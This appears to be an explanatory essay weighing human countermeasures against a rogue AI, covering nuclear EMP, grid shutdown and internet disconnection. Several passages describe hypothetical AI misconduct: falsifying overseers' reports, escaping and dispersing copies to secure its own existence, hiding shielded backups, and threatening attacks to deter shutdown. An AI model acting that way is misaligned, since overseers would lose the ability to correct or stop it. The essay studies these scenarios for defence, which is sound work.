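# Can Humanity Defend Itself Against an Advanced AI Without Harming Itself?

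## The argument and what it assumes

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the term *rogue AI* for a system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users. Most of their work is about preventing such a system from appearing. A smaller literature covers the *countermeasures* people could take if prevention failed: switching machines off, cutting network links, sending other software after the AI, or shielding themselves from its attacks.

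*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is one of the few detailed treatments of this question. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined three extreme measures: high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids; a shutdown of the global internet; and AI tools that would crowd out or delete the rogue system. He concluded that none is likely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world, and that the pulse and the shutdown would greatly harm people.

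Results of this kind feed a pessimistic argument about any conflict with a hostile AI. It has five steps:

1. People and AI depend on the same electricity, computers and networks. This is their *shared dependence*.
2. Whatever disables the AI therefore injures people as well.
3. The AI has no body that disease can harm, so it can use biological weapons. These injure people and leave machines alone, which makes them a *selective weapon*. People have no selective weapon to use against the AI.
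4. When the opponent is very capable, attack is easier than defence.
5. So human defence either fails or costs as much as defeat would.

The steps of this argument come from different writers. Vermeer gives the fullest support for step 2. He points out that industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control all run over the internet, so shutting it down without preparation would hurt people badly. He would consider an electromagnetic pulse only if it set the AI back more than it set back the people resisting it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes step 3 in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he observes that AI systems "may be immune to biological weapons" and that data centres may stand inside cities, where an attack on them would kill civilians. Part of step 4 comes from *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel's interview with the researcher Carl Shulman about how an AI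 takeover might go. Shulman expects an AI with great intelligence but very little equipment to favour attacks that mostly require knowledge, such as hacking and biological weapons.

### Gaps between the steps

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because two parties can depend on the same kind of resource without depending on the same supply of it. A data centre and a hospital both need electricity, yet a grid operator can often disconnect one and keep supplying the other. Vermeer notes that where authorities can identify specific targets, they might cut power to a cluster of data centres, or to a region, instead of using nuclear weapons. He left such local measures out of his study because he wanted options with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. His pessimism is about those options, so it's a mistake to apply it to every way of stopping an AI.

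Both claims in step 3 need qualifying. Disease cannot infect software, but an AI whose power stations and data centres need human staff is still vulnerable to a disease that kills those staff. People might also one day have a selective weapon of their own, such as a program that found and deleted copies of the rogue AI and did nothing else. Vermeer calls such tools highly speculative and worries that people could lose control of them too, but he also thinks they are more likely to work than his other two options and less destructive to human infrastructure.

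As for step 4, Shulman's point about cheap, knowledge-heavy attacks has to be weighed against the cost of defence. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a well-known scenario of AI takeover, argues that air filtering, ultraviolet light and rapid detection of new viruses, all under development, would make a clean victory for the AI much less realistic. Whether such defences would be enough is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between germs and computer networks.

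Step 5 compares the harm from a countermeasure with the harm from defeat without measuring either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose for good any real influence over the future. A catastrophe is none of these if people survive it, can rebuild, and still have a say in what happens next. A countermeasure that blacked out a continent for months could be appalling and still do far less harm than defeat. To claim that it would do as much harm, the pessimist has to show that people would not recover, and describing the blackout doesn't show that. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at every link in such a chain, including the failure of intervention and the failure of recovery.

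### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who accepts the argument may believe that defence is impossible, that it is possible but would do humanity terrible harm, or that it is possible only if people prepare in advance. These beliefs call for different policies.

If defence is impossible, no countermeasure would stop the AI, whatever people were willing to sacrifice, and time spent on countermeasures would be better spent on prevention. Vermeer leans this way in his closing remarks, where he argues that people without an effective remedy must make sure they never face the crisis. But he finds only that existing tools may not offer effective solutions, and the AI he has in mind has already spread across the globe.

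If defence is possible but would do terrible harm, the hard problem is deciding when to use it. Vermeer treats the electromagnetic pulse as an absolute last resort if gentler measures fail and the threat to human existence remains. Somebody would have to judge, probably in a hurry and with poor information, whether the danger justified wrecking the power supply of whole countries.

Vermeer's own reasoning gives the most support to the belief that defence depends on preparation. He assumed that nobody had coordinated anything beforehand. Without that assumption, he writes, rapid local, regional and national responses become available in place of one drastic global act. For example, he considers physically disconnecting the internet infeasible unless the network is rebuilt to allow prompt disconnection. Some years of engineering could therefore make an infeasible countermeasure workable.

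*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper which holds that engineers can design practical safeguards for American infrastructure even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. These safeguards are attractive because, as the post explains, they would work just as well against a human criminal or a hostile state with an obedient AI as against an AI that had escaped its controls. As the title suggests, hardening is worth trying, but no one should be confident that it will succeed.

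### What an AI physically needs

An AI is software, so it can't do anything without machines to run it. People also depend on what those machines need, but on some of it much more than the rest.

| Need | What it does for the AI | How far people share it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run the model; the largest models need many specialised processors | People need computers everywhere, but few essential services need the processors that large AI models use |
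| Electricity | Powers every moment of operation | Almost entirely: water, hospitals, heating and food storage use the same grid |
| Cooling | Keeps densely packed processors from overheating | Little: the cooling plant serves the data centre, though it may draw on public water and power |
| Network links | Let the AI copy itself, coordinate its copies and act on the outside world | Heavily: finance, industrial control and emergency services all use them |
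| Repair and supply | Replace failed parts, make new chips, keep fuel moving to power stations | Heavily: the same workers, factories and transport keep people alive |

Given the table, step 2 looks too broad, because the harm to people depends a good deal on which need a countermeasure attacks and how precisely. An attack on the whole grid would disrupt nearly everything people need, while an attack on one data centre's cooling would affect the AI and any other customers renting space in the building.

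The two sides also depend on electricity to different degrees, so losing this shared resource need not harm them equally. A processor without power stops immediately, or as soon as its batteries and generators run out. People would suffer in an outage, which could kill those on ventilators and, if it lasted, many others in a modern city. But humanity lived without electricity for nearly all of its history.

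An AI is weakest in repair and supply. Shulman told Patel that people could still physically destroy a rebellious AI's servers until it either had infrastructure that ran without human help or controlled human society. He noted that there are a limited number of giant server farms and that people can identify them. To do without people, the AI would need what he called a "seed", a stock of equipment compact enough to hide and versatile enough to rebuild industry from nothing. He considered this a very extreme technological demand because the supply chains behind chip factories are enormous, though he thought a sufficiently advanced AI might invent simpler ways of making things.

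The same requirement appears in work on extinction. According to The Sociable's summary of a report on the subject, an AI would need to meet four conditions to be a true extinction threat: aim at extinction, control key systems that link computers to physical equipment, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to survive and operate without human maintainers. An AI that met only the first three could still stop working if a pump broke and nobody repaired it.

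### How capable the AI is

The whole argument turns on two variables. One is capability.

A *limited AI* falls short of skilled people in many domains, but it can still do harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such a system can be hard to control if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions. An *advanced AI* can plan and act across most domains at or above the level of skilled people. Goldstein analyzes only systems with roughly human-level power, because the stronger one side becomes, the less it loses by fighting, and theories of war don't apply when the imbalance is extreme. A *vastly superhuman AI* would have that kind of advantage over humanity, and nobody can say with much confidence what would work against it.

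*AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, compares human-level AIs to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, similar in number to humanity and growing fast, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They would be a serious problem even without bodies on Earth. It is easy to underrate this threat when picturing a single clever hacker.

Whether the premises are true depends on the AI's capabilities. An AI might match the best human biologists and programmers but have no robots. If it caused a pandemic that killed most people, the power grid would fail without workers, and the AI would stop running soon afterwards. Its biological weapon would therefore not be selective, and step 3 would be false. If the AI instead had enough robots to run power stations, replace worn-out parts and eventually make new chips, it would keep working after the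 same pandemic, and step 3 would be true.

### Whether the AI is contained or dispersed

The other variable is where the AI runs. A *contained AI* runs only on known hardware that people can reach. A *dispersed AI* has working copies on many machines, some of them unknown.

An AI is dispersed if nobody both has a complete list of the machines it runs on and can reach all of them. Vox reported that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, but their operators know which ones, so these models are not dispersed in this sense.

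Suppose a rogue AI runs in only two data centres, and staff cut the power. Customers lose their services for a while, which is expensive and for some of them dangerous, but the harm is tiny compared with that of a failed grid, so step 2 is close to false. Now suppose the AI has copied itself to thousands of machines in thirty countries before anyone notices. Cutting power to the two original sites achieves very little. Authorities have to choose between a slow search and measures that disrupt whole regions or networks, which makes step 2 much more plausible. According to Vox, killing such an AI might mean killing the internet, or large parts of it.

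*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise simulating a crisis of the dispersed kind. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Containment helps only if people know that the AI has rebelled. Shulman describes one possible takeover in which they don't know and the AI has no need to escape. It takes over the servers that are supposed to contain it, falsifies the reports its overseers read, and lets people go on building data centres and robots for it. People know where the AI is but see no reason to shut it down. An AI could also stay where it is and threaten a biological attack to deter people from shutting it down.

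An AI's capability and its dispersal are partly linked, since a more capable AI is more likely to copy itself undetected. But a moderately capable AI might have a stronger motive to escape. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that could design a more powerful successor but judges this too risky because it doesn't know how to make the successor share its goals. So it flees and tries to secure its own existence. People would then face a dispersed opponent of only human-level ability, which they couldn't simply switch off but wouldn't be helpless against.

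### Where AI stands in late 2026

No published evidence shows that the kind of opponent the argument needs exists yet. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) caution that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated, and an AI's ability to maintain its own power, cooling and chip supply without people is surely one of them. But this doesn't prove that people are in control today. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, control is a matter of degree, and people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence, a possibility that has existed for a long time. An AI can cause this loss through disruption alone, without gaining control itself. The prospects for containment differ between models. The big commercial models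 run on hardware their operators know, but developers have published the weights of other models (the numbers that make up a trained system), which anyone with suitable machines can copy and run in private.

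## Electromagnetic pulse and loss of power as weapons against AI

A nuclear bomb exploding high above the ground produces a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* (HEMP), which might ruin electronics over a very wide area, including the AI's. The idea often comes up in discussions of how to stop a rogue AI. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complained that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved. He did the calculations in his RAND paper of November 2025.

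He wanted options that would work worldwide, so he ruled out conventional strikes on power stations and computing sites, as well as high-powered microwave weapons, after a brief look suggested to him that neither would scale. He also left out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He assumed an advanced AI that has dispersed or soon will, has some control over important physical systems, and can keep running without human maintainers. This is close to the hardest case, because a blackout couldn't also weaken the AI by disrupting the people who maintain it.

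### How the pulse reaches the ground

Much of the physics in the paper comes from Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)*, a technical study of the danger to the American grid written for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A nuclear bomb that explodes more than about 30 kilometres up releases gamma rays, which carry only around 0.1 per cent of its energy. The gamma rays travel down until the air is dense enough to stop them, roughly 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground, where they knock electrons off air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons in the same direction, so together they form an electric current. The current radiates a pulse towards the ground, much as the current in a transmitting antenna radiates a radio signal. People below feel no blast and receive no nuclear radiation.

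Engineers call this fast pulse E1. In the standard description, it peaks in a few billionths of a second and ends in well under a millionth. The benchmark for its peak strength is 50,000 volts per metre. A bigger bomb raises the peak only a little, because the radiation that drives the current also makes the air conductive, which weakens the field.

E1 carries little energy. Savage and colleagues calculated that the entire pulse from a 500-kiloton bomb, spread over about 3 million square kilometres, contains as much energy as the electricity a typical American household uses in 53 days. A 10-kilowatt FM radio station a mile away delivers as much energy to each square metre in about three minutes as the pulse does. E1 is dangerous because it delivers that energy within tens of nanoseconds, at a field strength about 73,500 times that of the radio signal.

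A slow component, E3, follows. The explosion and the rising cloud of hot debris distort the Earth's magnetic field, and the disturbance drives currents through long conductors. Lee and Overbye (2018), in *Comparing the Impact of HEMP Electric Field Waveforms on a Synthetic Grid*, describe these as slowly varying direct currents in transmission lines, and note that earlier assessments used peak fields of 24 and 40 volts per kilometre. Forty volts per kilometre is more than a million times weaker than the E1 benchmark. But a transmission line collects it along its whole length. If the field were uniform and pointed along the line, 200 kilometres of line would pick up 8,000 volts. Grids carry alternating current, and a stray direct current can overheat their large transformers. E3 therefore endangers power lines and transformers, while small electronics have more to fear from E1. (An intermediate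 component, E2, resembles lightning.)

Vermeer examined a strategy that relies only on E1 to damage the AI's hardware. A nuclear explosion inevitably produces E3 too, so he counts E3's effects on the grid as part of the collateral damage.

### From a field to a broken chip

The voltage that the pulse induces in a short piece of metal is roughly the field strength multiplied by the length. In a field of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor 1 centimetre long picks up 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts, and one 10 centimetres long picks up 5,000. Modern chips work at a few volts. Long cables are worse. In one example from Savage and colleagues, a 100-metre overhead wire carried currents of up to hundreds of amps.

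An electromagnetic pulse may damage equipment permanently or only disrupt it until it is restarted. The difference matters because an AI whose servers all reboot an hour later is barely harmed. Even a weak pulse can permanently damage equipment that is switched on. If the pulse causes a short circuit inside a device, the device's own power supply may burn out the affected component.

Shielding reduces all these numbers. Engineers measure it in decibels, and every 20 decibels cuts the field strength inside by a factor of 10. According to Vermeer, a windowless building with metal siding provides 20 decibels of shielding. Masonry and concrete provide less, but still a useful amount.

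The field is also far below its peak in most places. In Savage and colleagues' example of a bomb exploding at 75 kilometres, the average field over the whole exposed area is about a tenth of the maximum. Combining the two reductions gives these rough figures.

| Where the 1 cm conductor is | Field (volts per metre) | Induced voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, at the strongest point | 50,000 | 500 |
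| At the strongest point, behind 20 decibels of shielding | 5,000 | 50 |
| Outdoors, at the average field | about 5,000 | about 50 |
| At the average field, behind 20 decibels of shielding | about 500 | about 5 |

Five volts is not much more than the few volts a circuit already runs on. The table somewhat understates the AI's vulnerability, because a real server is attached to cables that pick up much more. But data centres send most of their traffic over optical fibre cables, which carry no current unless they contain metal, and surge protectors can guard the power supply.

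An AI with time to prepare could protect its hardware much better than an ordinary building would. A complete metal enclosure keeps out almost all of a pulse's energy, but a working building needs doors, air, water and cables. Savage and colleagues explain that energy leaks in through the openings for each of these, and even through the seams between bolted plates. Remedies include welded seams, filters on each cable and narrow metal ducts for air. They cost money and require care, but engineers have known how to build them for decades.

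### How many explosions it would take

The pulse reaches every place within line of sight of the explosion. For a burst at 75 kilometres, that is a circle about 970 kilometres in radius. A higher burst widens the circle, but the peak field weakens as the height increases beyond somewhat less than 100 kilometres. The field's strength also varies within the circle, depending on the angle at which the rays cross the Earth's magnetic field. For explosions north of the equator, the field is strongest a little south of the point beneath the bomb and almost vanishes at a spot to the north. Engineers call maps of the field "smile diagrams" because the zones of equal strength look like a grin.

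Vermeer used one of these maps to estimate that the field exceeds 75 per cent of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, which is roughly the size of South Korea and about 3 per cent of the area the pulse reaches. The contiguous United States covers some 8 million square kilometres, so it would take 80 explosions to cover it. He puts the number at 50 to 100. For a worldwide attack, he assumes that a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would need a strong pulse. Covering those 15 million square kilometres would take 150 explosions.

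He acknowledges that all of this is rough. The strong zones are curved and wouldn't fit together neatly, so complete coverage would probably take more bombs than the division suggests. The explosions would also have to come one after another, because each one ionises the upper atmosphere and the next would work poorly until the ionisation subsided. Nobody knows how long that takes. In the meantime the AI, warned by the first explosion, could switch off machines, unplug long cables and copy itself to places the next bomb wouldn't reach.

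EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* gives a very different figure. It describes a 2019 study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that utilities support, and reports that a single explosion 125 miles (200 kilometres) up can spread E1 over about 3 million square miles, nearly the area of the contiguous United States. The two figures are consistent because one bomb can expose the whole country to a pulse that is mostly weak, but making the pulse strong everywhere would take dozens.

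HEMP is a poor weapon against AI in particular because long power lines can collect a damaging amount of energy from a weak field, while chips inside a metal building may be unharmed. A small attack would probably damage the grid everyone shares without destroying the processors.

### Vermeer's four conditions

Vermeer concludes that HEMP would be viable only if the pulse did enough damage to the electronics, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the attack hurt the AI's efforts more than humanity's, and no adversary responded with a massive nuclear attack.

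He thinks the damage to electronics is unknowable without setting off a real pulse. Laboratory work narrows the uncertainty a little. EPRI exposed equipment to simulated E1 pulses and also injected surges directly into its cables. Much of this testing concerned digital protective relays, which detect faults on a power line and disconnect it. Combining the results with a model of the grid, EPRI estimated that a moderately powerful pulse could disrupt or damage about 5 per cent of the relays at the ends of transmission lines across an interconnection, one of the very large grids that supply North America. A more severe pulse could affect about 15 per cent. Relays aren't servers, but most of them would keep working despite being exposed and attached to long cables, which is a bad sign for a plan to destroy computers in shielded buildings.

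Some specialists think EPRI was too optimistic. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (2019), a group sponsored by the Air Force, argued that the tests underestimated failure rates and that EPRI placed its hypothetical explosions at longitudes that would not produce the strongest fields. It also objected to the suggestion that only megaton-class weapons cause serious effects. This last objection has good support, since Savage and colleagues state that the peak of E1 correlates poorly with a bomb's explosive power. But the dispute is about how easily the grid would fail, so if the critics are right, both the AI and everyone else would lose more of their power supply.

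The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads, so 150 is possible. But the strength of E1 depends on a bomb's output of gamma rays and high-energy X-rays, which varies by design, and each warhead would need a vehicle that could deliver it to the right height. Vermeer is willing to assume that enough weapons exist, or that the government could acquire them, for a limited set of targets such as all the data centres in one country. But people who knew where those data centres were could often cut off their electricity instead.

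The danger of retaliation looks even harder to remove. The attack would look like the start of a nuclear war to foreign governments, including allies. They would detect American missiles rising and have minutes to decide whether to believe the story about a rogue AI. Vermeer says that only multilateral communication and credible signals of intent could prevent nuclear retaliation. Both would be difficult to arrange during a crisis, especially if the AI could forge or interrupt messages. The United States could reduce the risk by confining the explosions to its own airspace, but copies of the AI abroad would then survive, and a pulse that reaches 970 kilometres in every direction would still cross into Canada and Mexico.

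Meeting some of the conditions also makes others harder to meet. An attacker would use more bombs, placed closer together, to be surer of destroying shielded computers. This would use up more of the arsenal, destroy more of what people need to survive, and give foreign governments more reason to think they are under attack. A smaller campaign would be less provocative and less destructive, but it would leave most of the chips running. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions could be met at once, especially in a worldwide attack, and that seems right.

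### What people would suffer

The only direct experience with E1 comes from a few American and Soviet tests in 1962. Starfish Prime, the best-known American test, detonated a bomb of about 1.4 megatons roughly 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The only substantial infrastructure within reach was far away in Hawaii, where some equipment malfunctioned or broke. The Soviet tests are more informative because they took place over land. According to Savage and colleagues, those tests damaged long communication lines, power-line insulators, diesel generators and radar systems.

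Neither result should be given too much weight, because the electronics of 1962 relied on vacuum tubes and the grid on bulky electromechanical relays, both much hardier than modern microchips. Savage and colleagues expect E1 to be a bigger problem today, but they dismiss the idea that every electronic device would fail and society would return to the Stone Age. For example, they doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would stop working, though they ask how long the rest could run if a power failure interrupted the supply of petrol.

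Most of the harm to people would come through this indirect route. The EMP Commission, which the US Congress created in 2002 to assess the danger, concluded that the electric power system was among the most worrying parts of the nation's infrastructure. Radasky (2014), in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse*, warned that a nuclear explosion in space above any continent could make the exposed grids collapse, and that communications, transport, finance, emergency services, food and water could then fail or barely function. The executive summary of a grid study from FERC, the American energy regulator, lists both high-altitude EMP and severe solar storms as threats that could devastate electrical infrastructure.

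EPRI's findings are milder. It judged that E3 could black out a region of several states, but it didn't expect immediate and widespread damage to transformers. It thought E1 was unlikely to immediately black out a whole interconnection, though damaged relays could hamper recovery. It found no support for the belief that HEMP would cause nationwide blackouts lasting years. But the study covered only the transmission system, although EPRI Journal quotes the institute's program manager as saying that a pulse "would hit everything". The study left out power stations, local distribution and the equipment that customers plug in.

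The most alarming estimate in circulation of how many people would die comes from a 2008 congressional hearing. A congressman described a novel in which about nine in ten Americans were dead a year after an attack, and William Graham, the chairman of the EMP Commission, replied that this was in the right range. He reasoned that the country might support about 30 million people as a mainly rural economy. This is a guess about how many people the land could feed without modern infrastructure, not the result of modeling how a blackout would unfold, and it assumes that the power stays off nearly everywhere for a very long time.

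The main dispute is over how long the blackout would last. If engineers restored most power within two weeks, the dead would mainly be people who depended on medical equipment, refrigerated drugs, heating or clean water. If repairs took a year, hunger and disease could kill far more people. No modern country has gone through a year-long blackout of this kind, so researchers cannot check their estimates against a real case. *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2.0* (Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio, 2019) treats the threat as very serious but says there is little consensus on the extent of the damage.

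Using HEMP against an AI would probably be worse than the attacks in most of these assessments. EPRI's percentages are for a single pulse, while Vermeer's estimate for the contiguous United States is 50 to 100 explosions. EPRI recommends that utilities keep spare relays and transformers, which is sensible against one bomb. But dozens of pulses could exhaust the spares, and in a worldwide attack no undamaged neighbour could send more, so EPRI's reassurance doesn't apply here. Even Graham's figure leaves tens of millions of Americans alive, so the attack would still be a lesser disaster than extinction. However, nobody could be confident beforehand that it would eliminate the AI.

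### Switching off the grid, or bombing the power stations

An attacker can cut off an AI's electricity without a nuclear pulse. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider what governments could do in an emergency. They regard shutting down an AI that runs only in data centres as relatively straightforward, but are unsure whether it is technically feasible to shut down one that has spread to personal computers and other scattered machines. They suggest research into three last resorts: turning off parts of the grid, electromagnetic weapons, and cyber weapons that could reach almost everywhere.

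An orderly shutdown does less lasting harm than other ways of cutting power to a large area. Operators can restore power by closing the switches they opened. They can also warn hospitals, start with the regions where the AI is most active, and restore water pumps before shops and offices. People would still die in a long outage, and restarting a large grid from nothing is slow and delicate, but the transformers and power stations would be intact.

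A shutdown also has two weaknesses against the AI. Data centres usually have batteries and generators, so the outage would have to last longer than their fuel. Turning a computer off also doesn't erase its disks, so any copy of the AI set to start automatically would run again when the power returned. A blackout therefore only gains time, and the harm it does is justified only if people use that time to find and wipe the infected machines, which is difficult without electricity.

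Strikes on power stations would cut power for much longer because the stations would have to be rebuilt. They would therefore also do much more harm to people, who need the same stations to recover. A data centre with its own generating plant would keep running until that plant was attacked too, and bombing stations in another country would be an act of war. The strikes thus have most of the disadvantages of HEMP without its reach. They make sense mainly where a shutdown isn't available because the operators refuse to cooperate or the AI has taken control of the grid's switches.

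A prolonged loss of power could also endanger nuclear power stations, which need electricity for cooling even after their reactors stop. Stuckenberg and colleagues list the resilience of these stations among their main concerns.

### Data centres among people

AI often runs near people or on power lines it shares with them, which makes all these measures harder to accept. Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburb of Washington, has one of the densest concentrations of data centres in the world. A conventional attack on buildings there would endanger the staff and the surrounding neighbourhoods. Cutting the electricity would do less harm, but how much less depends on the wiring. If a data centre shares a substation with homes and a hospital, the utility may have to black them all out, or spend time rearranging connections while the AI keeps running.

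HEMP can't be confined to a small target. If the United States used it to expose the Virginia data centres to a near-peak field, the strong zone would be the size of South Korea and would almost certainly include Washington. A weaker pulse would reach Boston, Detroit and Charlotte. An attack on a few dozen buildings would therefore put several of the country's largest cities at risk, along with much of the government that would have to manage the consequences.

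Companies put data centres near customers, fibre routes and power supplies for commercial reasons, which would give a rogue AI some protection even if it never planned to hide behind civilians. An AI that did plan ahead might choose sites where an attack would be especially harmful to people.

### Who would recover first

Vermeer says that authorities would need to be sure an attack would not do more harm than the AI. That comparison has to include the weeks after the attack, when the AI may have the advantage.

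A trained AI is a set of files. Someone, or the AI itself, could store a copy on an unplugged disk inside a metal box, where a pulse would have almost no way to reach it. To start again, the AI would need that copy, enough surviving processors to run it, and a source of power. One shielded site with a generator might be sufficient. But a society needs water, food, medicine and transport in every town at once, and these systems depend on each other.

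Suppose, for illustration, that an attack destroyed 95 per cent of the AI's processors and blacked out a continent for three months. The surviving 5 per cent could be running again the next day, while the people responsible for finding them would have no network, little fuel and more urgent problems. Armed forces would be affected too because, as Stuckenberg and colleagues point out, they rely on the same infrastructure as civilians. Vermeer, discussing shielded robots and restored backups, argues that if the AI could survive and thrive after the pulse, people would have crippled the computers, communications and power they needed to keep fighting it.

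Such an attack would still weaken the AI. With a twentieth of its processors, it could run far fewer copies of itself and would lose the planning and labour the rest had supplied. If it had no chip factories of its own, it couldn't replace the lost processors. Its generators might also fail, as some did in the Soviet tests. An AI that relied on human technicians would be in serious trouble once they left to look after their families. The pulse might harm such an AI's plans more than humanity's, provided that people had kept enough protected equipment to finish defeating it.

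But an AI that needs human staff and has no protected reserves is also the one people have the best chance of stopping by other means. The case for a nuclear pulse is strongest against an AI that has spread too far to disconnect but still can't survive without the grid. Such an AI could exist, at least for a while, but leaders would have to recognise it and act before it had built its shelters.

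## Shutting down networks and sending software against the AI

A nuclear pulse would destroy equipment that people need to survive. Cutting the AI's network links seems less harmful, because it would leave computers and power stations intact and engineers could reconnect them later. Without those links, the AI couldn't copy itself onto other machines, and its existing copies couldn't coordinate. Vermeer examined three ways of shutting down the global internet and two kinds of software that would attack the AI from inside the network. As with the pulse, he assumed that the AI was advanced and dispersed and that the United States acted alone.

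### How the internet holds together

The internet consists of separately run networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's count, belonging to telephone companies, universities, banks, cloud providers and others. Every connected machine has a numerical address. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and they pass the announcement on, so a message can travel from one network to the next until it arrives. These announcements follow the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If one route disappears, traffic usually moves to another.

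When someone types the name of a hospital's website, their computer looks up the matching numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), a directory spread over many servers. The root servers, at the top of the system, direct enquiries about names ending in .com or .org to the servers responsible for each ending. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, but each "server" is a group of machines, and nearly 2,000 copies operate around the world.

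All of this runs on physical links. Networks plug into each other's equipment in buildings called internet exchange points. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99 per cent of the traffic between continents.

### Three ways to switch it off

One way to shut down the internet is to stop it routing traffic. A small group of backbone companies, called Tier 1 providers, can reach every part of the internet through agreements with one another. Vermeer thinks nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew their BGP announcements, which networks use to route traffic to each other, at the same time. But the American government would need control of almost all of these companies at once, and most are probably foreign. It might be able to coerce the American ones, but that could cut the United States off from the rest of the world and leave copies of the AI on both sides.

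Redundancy would make this plan less effective even if the companies cooperate. Smaller networks also connect to each other directly, and monitoring systems would detect such an abrupt change and might reverse it automatically. The AI may also need the backbone less than people do, because it needs only some path between machines it already controls, while a bank's customer has to reach that particular bank. Vermeer suspects that a highly capable AI could easily set up new routes through those machines, so the shutdown would not cut it off.

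Turning off the directory would be easier politically. Nine of the 12 root server operators are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But names would keep working for a while, because many other servers store recent answers and network administrators often keep a copy of the root file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day, so a one-day shutdown would be nearly over before it took effect.

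It might not do much even then. DNS exists because people remember names better than numbers, and software can store the numbers. The AI's own copies could therefore stay in touch, though it might have some trouble with services it doesn't control, such as rented cloud computers, because these often look each other up by name.

Physical disconnection doesn't have this weakness, since a list of addresses is no use if the cable is unplugged, but the number of cables makes it difficult. Vermeer cites two counts of active exchange points, one over 1,000 and the other over 1,500, and more than 600 submarine cables active or planned in early 2025. Disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and almost every government would have to agree. Large technology companies also own private links that bypass the public exchanges, and satellites bypass the cables.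 Vermeer considers complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time.

A partial shutdown might be feasible, because a few exchanges carry a disproportionate share of the traffic. Vermeer thinks closing the 10 to 20 largest, along with some important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Whether that would stop the AI depends on what it uses the network for.

### What a slow network does to an AI

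After a partial shutdown, traffic would have to share the remaining links. Suppose the AI's files take up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and its copies coordinate through messages of 10 kilobytes, or about 1,500 words each.

| Speed of the link | Time to copy the whole AI | Time to send one message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | About a hundredth of a second |
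| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | Just under a second |

Making the network 10,000 times slower would almost stop the AI from spreading, but its existing copies could still coordinate nearly as well as before because they would need very little bandwidth to do so. Even a few surviving satellite links might be enough.

A slow network would do more harm to an AI that had split itself into pieces. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider autonomous cyberweapons that run different parts of one model on machines in different regions. They accept that delays and limited bandwidth could significantly degrade such a system, but they think developers will probably solve these engineering problems within a few years. An AI with a complete copy at each site wouldn't have this weakness. Dubber and Lazar argue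 that once the copies have dispersed, cutting a single link or seizing a single machine won't neutralise the agent.

### What people would lose

A card payment usually requires a message to a bank. Hospitals fetch records and test results over networks, shops and factories use them to order supplies, and emergency services use them to share information and direct crews. Without networks, staff can use paper, cash and radio for a while, but many organisations no longer keep enough stock or trained people to work that way for long.

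Governments shut down the internet often enough to give some idea of the cost. *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025*, by the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet, counts 916 shutdowns in 61 countries, 70.8 per cent of which lasted a day or less. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, by Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, estimates that deliberate shutdowns in 28 countries cost $19.7 billion that year. The estimate includes blocks on social media as well as full blackouts.

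The cost of an internet shutdown depends heavily on which country goes offline. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) puts the total for 2022 at $24.6 billion, including about $21.6 billion for Russia. The Internet Society (2026) found that Asia and Africa had the most and the longest shutdowns, so there is less evidence about North America and western Europe.

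The most useful recent case is Iran. Its government cut off the outside internet on 28 February 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes, and began to restore it 88 days later. About 90 million people lost access. According to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*, cross-border traffic stayed below 1 per cent of its earlier average for nearly all of the first 52 days. A representative of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30–40 million a day and indirect losses at $70–80 million. He said 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses could lose their jobs. At $80 million a day, 88 days would cost about $7 billion, or nearly $80 per person.

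The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reported that traffic was still at only about 40 per cent of its earlier level when connections had returned to about 86 per cent.

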